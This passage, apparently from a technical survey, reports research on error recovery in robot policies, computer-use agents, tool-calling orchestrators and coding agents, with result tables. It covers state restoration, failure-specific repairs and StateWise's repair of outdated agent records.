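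Li and colleagues then tried to improve π0.5's recovery on LIBERO.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| continue from the deviated state | 64.4% |
| start 30 steps earlier | 74.0% |
| continue until a monitor raises an alarm, then go back 30 steps | 77.0% |
| let a correction policy act for 30 steps | 71.2% |
| continue until a monitor raises an alarm, then let the correction policy act for 30 steps | 75.5% |

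The correction policy learned from cases where π0.5 usually failed and another policy usually succeeded. The monitor is a vision-language model trained to distinguish images taken before a deviation from those taken after it.

Going back 30 steps is easy in a simulator, which can restore an earlier state exactly, but a real robot would have to pick up whatever it had dropped. The monitor's usefulness in normal operation is also uncertain, because it started running only after the deviation had occurred. A similar monitor for RoboTwin misclassified about 13 percent of normal images, and a single alarm was enough to trigger a recovery, so a robot using it might often interrupt a normal run for no reason.

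### Returning a computer to an earlier state

Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard, guided by screenshots. An agent that is tidying a folder may finish the job but overwrite a file that its user wanted to keep. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested whether these agents could return a computer to its state before a mistake. Each test had four stages:

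1. Let an agent complete a task, then replay its actions three times. Keep the run only if every replay succeeds.
2. Choose a state along the run as the target. From there, prompt the same model to go wrong, usually by one action in the short tests and by up to five in the long ones.
3. Let the agent or a dedicated recovery policy try to restore the target state.
4. Replay the rest of the original actions. Count the recovery as successful if the task succeeds and the restored screen almost exactly matches the target.

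The replay can reveal changes that a screenshot doesn't show, such as a different setting in a hidden file. Like a monitor based on regression, it tests whether the remaining steps still work. The screenshot comparison is stricter and can reject a state from which the agent could have finished.

Bang and colleagues compared two kinds of recovery. In the first, the same agent continued with its usual instructions. In the second, a dedicated policy took over. It used the same underlying model but was instructed to restore the target state and given a screenshot of it. Some versions also received a record or summary of earlier actions.

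The dedicated policy's success rate was higher by an average of 17.86 percentage points across Linux and Windows tasks. The models therefore already had some ability to go back, but the usual instructions seldom brought it out. EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer use, recovered poorly under both arrangements. Bang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on runs that only move forward may weaken a model's ability to go back. The delivery robot that never saw a slip during training has a similar problem.

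The researchers also measured the effect on whole tasks, using a separate language model to check for errors and, in another call, to select the state to return to. The table shows results for Linux tasks. The first two columns of figures give the same agent's recovery rate under different limits on its actions, and the last two give the share of whole tasks completed.

| Model | Same agent, up to 2 actions | Same agent, up to 10 actions | Tasks completed without recovery policy | Tasks completed with recovery policy |
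|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% | 70.3 ± 0.7% | 71.8 ± 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% | 38.8 ± 0.6% | 41.6 ± 4.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 17.3 ± 1.6% | 15.7 ± 0.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 54.9 ± 4.4% | 51.6 ± 2.5% |

The first three models recovered less often when allowed more actions, probably because the agent keeps working towards its goal and moves further from the earlier state. An agent that corrects its mistake on the way forward fails this test even if it would go on to finish the task. The low rates therefore show that agents rarely return to the earlier state, but don't measure how often they recover in other ways.

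The effects on whole tasks were small. Two models improved and two got worse, but each figure comes from only two runs, and most differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The best result came from a separate set of three runs with Qwen3.5-9B, in which the recovery policy saw the history up to the target state and the share of completed tasks rose from 39.4 to 44.3 percent.

A failed restoration can mislead the agent that takes over. In one case, the agent was supposed to select text and then click an alignment button. The cursor was already over the button in the restored state, so the agent clicked it without selecting the text. In another case, a terminal window covered the font menu, but the agent scrolled as if the menu were still open.

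Judging whether two computer states are equivalent is difficult even for people. Bang and colleagues took 50 cases where their test disagreed with GPT-5.4's judgement and showed them to human annotators. The annotators sided with the test 54 percent of the time, little better than chance.

### Choosing a repair for each kind of failure

Other software agents call tools, such as a search service, a calculator or a customer database. A language model decides what to do, and a program called an orchestrator passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. When a call fails, many orchestrators repeat it or ask the model for a new plan, whatever the cause. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes an orchestrator that classifies the failure and then selects a matching repair.

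| Failure | Repairs to try first |
|---|---|
| a tool is slow or unavailable | wait and retry, or use an equivalent tool |
| the request has invalid arguments | correct the arguments |
| the output is incomplete or unreadable | ask for a corrected output, or use another tool |
| the information is out of date | retrieve it again |
| two sources disagree | consult an independent source |
| the answer is plausible but unsupported | find evidence and write a new answer |
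| the agent repeats itself without progress | stop the loop and replan from a stable point |

The orchestrator looks for the repair that uses the fewest resources among those that are likely to work and fit its budget. It tries local repairs first, such as correcting an argument, because they keep the work already done. It replans, asks a person or gives up only when local repairs are unsuitable or have failed. After each repair, a verifier checks the result, and a rejection counts as a new failure.

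The budget has separate limits for retries, new plans, substitute tools, calls to a stronger model, time and cost. Failed repairs also count against it. Retrying relies on a fairness assumption, and the budget stops the agent from retrying forever when that assumption is wrong.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested the orchestrator on 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools. They introduced seven kinds of fault at six rates, from zero to a 50 percent chance at each eligible step. The cost in the table is the average number of calls to tools, models and the verifier per task.

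| Method | Tasks completed | Completed at the two highest fault rates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed sequence, no recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% | 1.61 |
| retry only | 94.5% | 86.7% | 2.24 |
| alternate between reasoning and acting | 94.1% | 85.7% | 3.63 |
| make a new plan after each failure | 93.8% | 85.2% | 3.63 |
| self-healing orchestrator | 98.8% | 97.3% | 3.25 |

Retrying was nearly as effective when faults were rare, and it cost about a third less. Choosing the right repair mattered more when the agent had few recovery attempts. In a separate test that allowed only one, the orchestrator completed 94.0 percent of tasks, compared with 88.2 percent for replanning and 85.3 percent for retrying. With five attempts, all three methods completed at least 99 percent.

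Another test separated the effect of diagnosing failures from the effect of extra attempts. Without the part that classifies failures, the orchestrator's success rate fell from 99.3 to 95.7 percent, close to the rate for simple retries in the main experiment.

Plausible but wrong outputs caused a different problem because they triggered no error message. Methods without a verifier returned wrong answers in 13 to 18 percent of these runs, while the orchestrator with a verifier returned none. But the verifier used the success criteria that the researchers had written for each task, which a deployed system would usually lack.

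The researchers also designed both the faults and the repairs, so the repairs may have suited the faults unusually well. In a small test with a live language model, the orchestrator completed all 30 runs, but so did retrying and replanning. This shows that the orchestrator can work with a real model, but not that it is better than simpler methods in practice.

### Repairing records before acting

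Some coding agents keep records between tasks, such as where a file is or which parts of a project they may change. If a record goes out of date, blocking one bad action doesn't correct the record, so it can cause another. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng et al., 2026) examined 100 real coding sessions and found 40 in which outdated or unsuitable information appeared to contribute to a failure, a correction by the user or an unsafe change. The count is approximate because a language model identified the candidates before the evidence was checked.

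In their main example, an agent's record shows that a branch, or working copy, of a project is unprotected. The project's owners have since protected it, but the agent proposes to overwrite its history. StateWise intervenes before the agent acts:

1. **Find the records that matter.** Remove or change one record at a time, ask the agent to plan again, and see whether its proposed action changes.
2. **Check those records.** Look at their age, source and scope. If this doesn't settle the matter, inspect the project without changing it, or ask the developer about their intentions.
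3. **Repair any wrong record.** Save the correction, the evidence for it and the situations where it applies.
4. **Plan again.** Check the new action against the repaired records, safety rules and permissions. Stop if an important record is still in doubt.

In the example, StateWise corrects the record, and the agent submits its changes for review instead of overwriting the branch.

The first step finds what an action depends on, as regression does in a monitor, but by experiment instead of from a model of the actions. It can miss a dependence that involves several records. If two outdated records each lead the agent to the same bad action, removing only one may not change the action. StateWise keeps some doubtful records for checking, but Peng and colleagues' experiments used only one faulty record at a time.

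The main test had 150 coding cases. The agent had to make a change in 125 of them and stop in the other 25.

| Condition | Correct and safe | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| correct record | 80.7% | 0% |
| wrong record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| wrong record, agent asks for approval | 36.0% | 0% |
| wrong record, StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the record prevented most of the unsafe actions but also removed information that the agent needed. Asking for approval prevented all the unsafe actions but left most of the work undone. StateWise did better with a wrong record than the ordinary agent did with a correct one, so some of its advantage must come from its other checks and its questions to the developer.

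Peng and colleagues compared StateWise with more methods on a second set of 150 cases. StateWise was correct in 88.7 percent of them, and CRITIC, which uses feedback from tools to correct a model's output, in 48.0 percent. An agent reminded to check the current state of the project was correct in 42.0 percent. It checked in 105 of the 150 cases, but often didn't identify and correct the record that mattered.

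StateWise benefited mainly from checking and repairing records. Removing the checking step lowered its success rate in the main test by 78.7 percentage points, and removing saved repairs lowered it by 76.7. Removing the final check on the new action lowered it by only 2.7 points.

The repairs also helped with later tasks. The researchers ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing everything except the stored records between tasks. After StateWise had the chance to repair a wrong record in the first task, the agent completed all three later tasks correctly in 90.6 percent of sequences, compared with 87.5 percent for agents that started with correct records.

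### What is missing without an explicit model

Learned systems can still detect deviations, plan a way back, call a prepared handler and limit the resources recovery uses. But they often rely on explicit information that people supply. The self-healing orchestrator needs a table of failures and repairs. StateWise needs a description of each tool, the records that can affect it, and safe ways to check them. Three parts of the planning approach are harder to replace.

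**A list of reachable states.** The forward pass described earlier requires knowing the possible outcomes of each action. Ross and colleagues point out that when these are unknown, the only way to find out which states a policy visits is to run it and take samples. If the delivery robot slips into L in one run out of ten, 20 test runs still have a 12 percent chance of missing L. Rarer states need many more runs, and the results don't show which states are missing.

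Without a list of states and outcomes, the backward pass can't prove that a learned policy is complete, meaning that the machine can always still reach its goal. Tests can only estimate how often the policy fails in situations like those tested. For example, no unsafe actions occurred in StateWise's 150 main cases, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If people can write an explicit model of the policy's surroundings, a program can use it to find and repair faults in the network's choices, as in Schmalz and Jain's work, but the result is only as reliable as the model.

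In the delivery robot's model, "return" always leads from L to S, so a planner can rely on it as an undo. Software often has no such action. Bang and colleagues note that an agent usually can't reset a live website or operating system, that replaying a long series of actions takes a lot of resources, and that a browser's "back" command doesn't help with other programs.

Some actions can't be undone. For purchases, account changes and messages to other people, Suresh Babu and Agrawal recommend stricter checks and, where necessary, a person's approval. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, an agent that treats this as an ordinary timeout may retry and pay twice.
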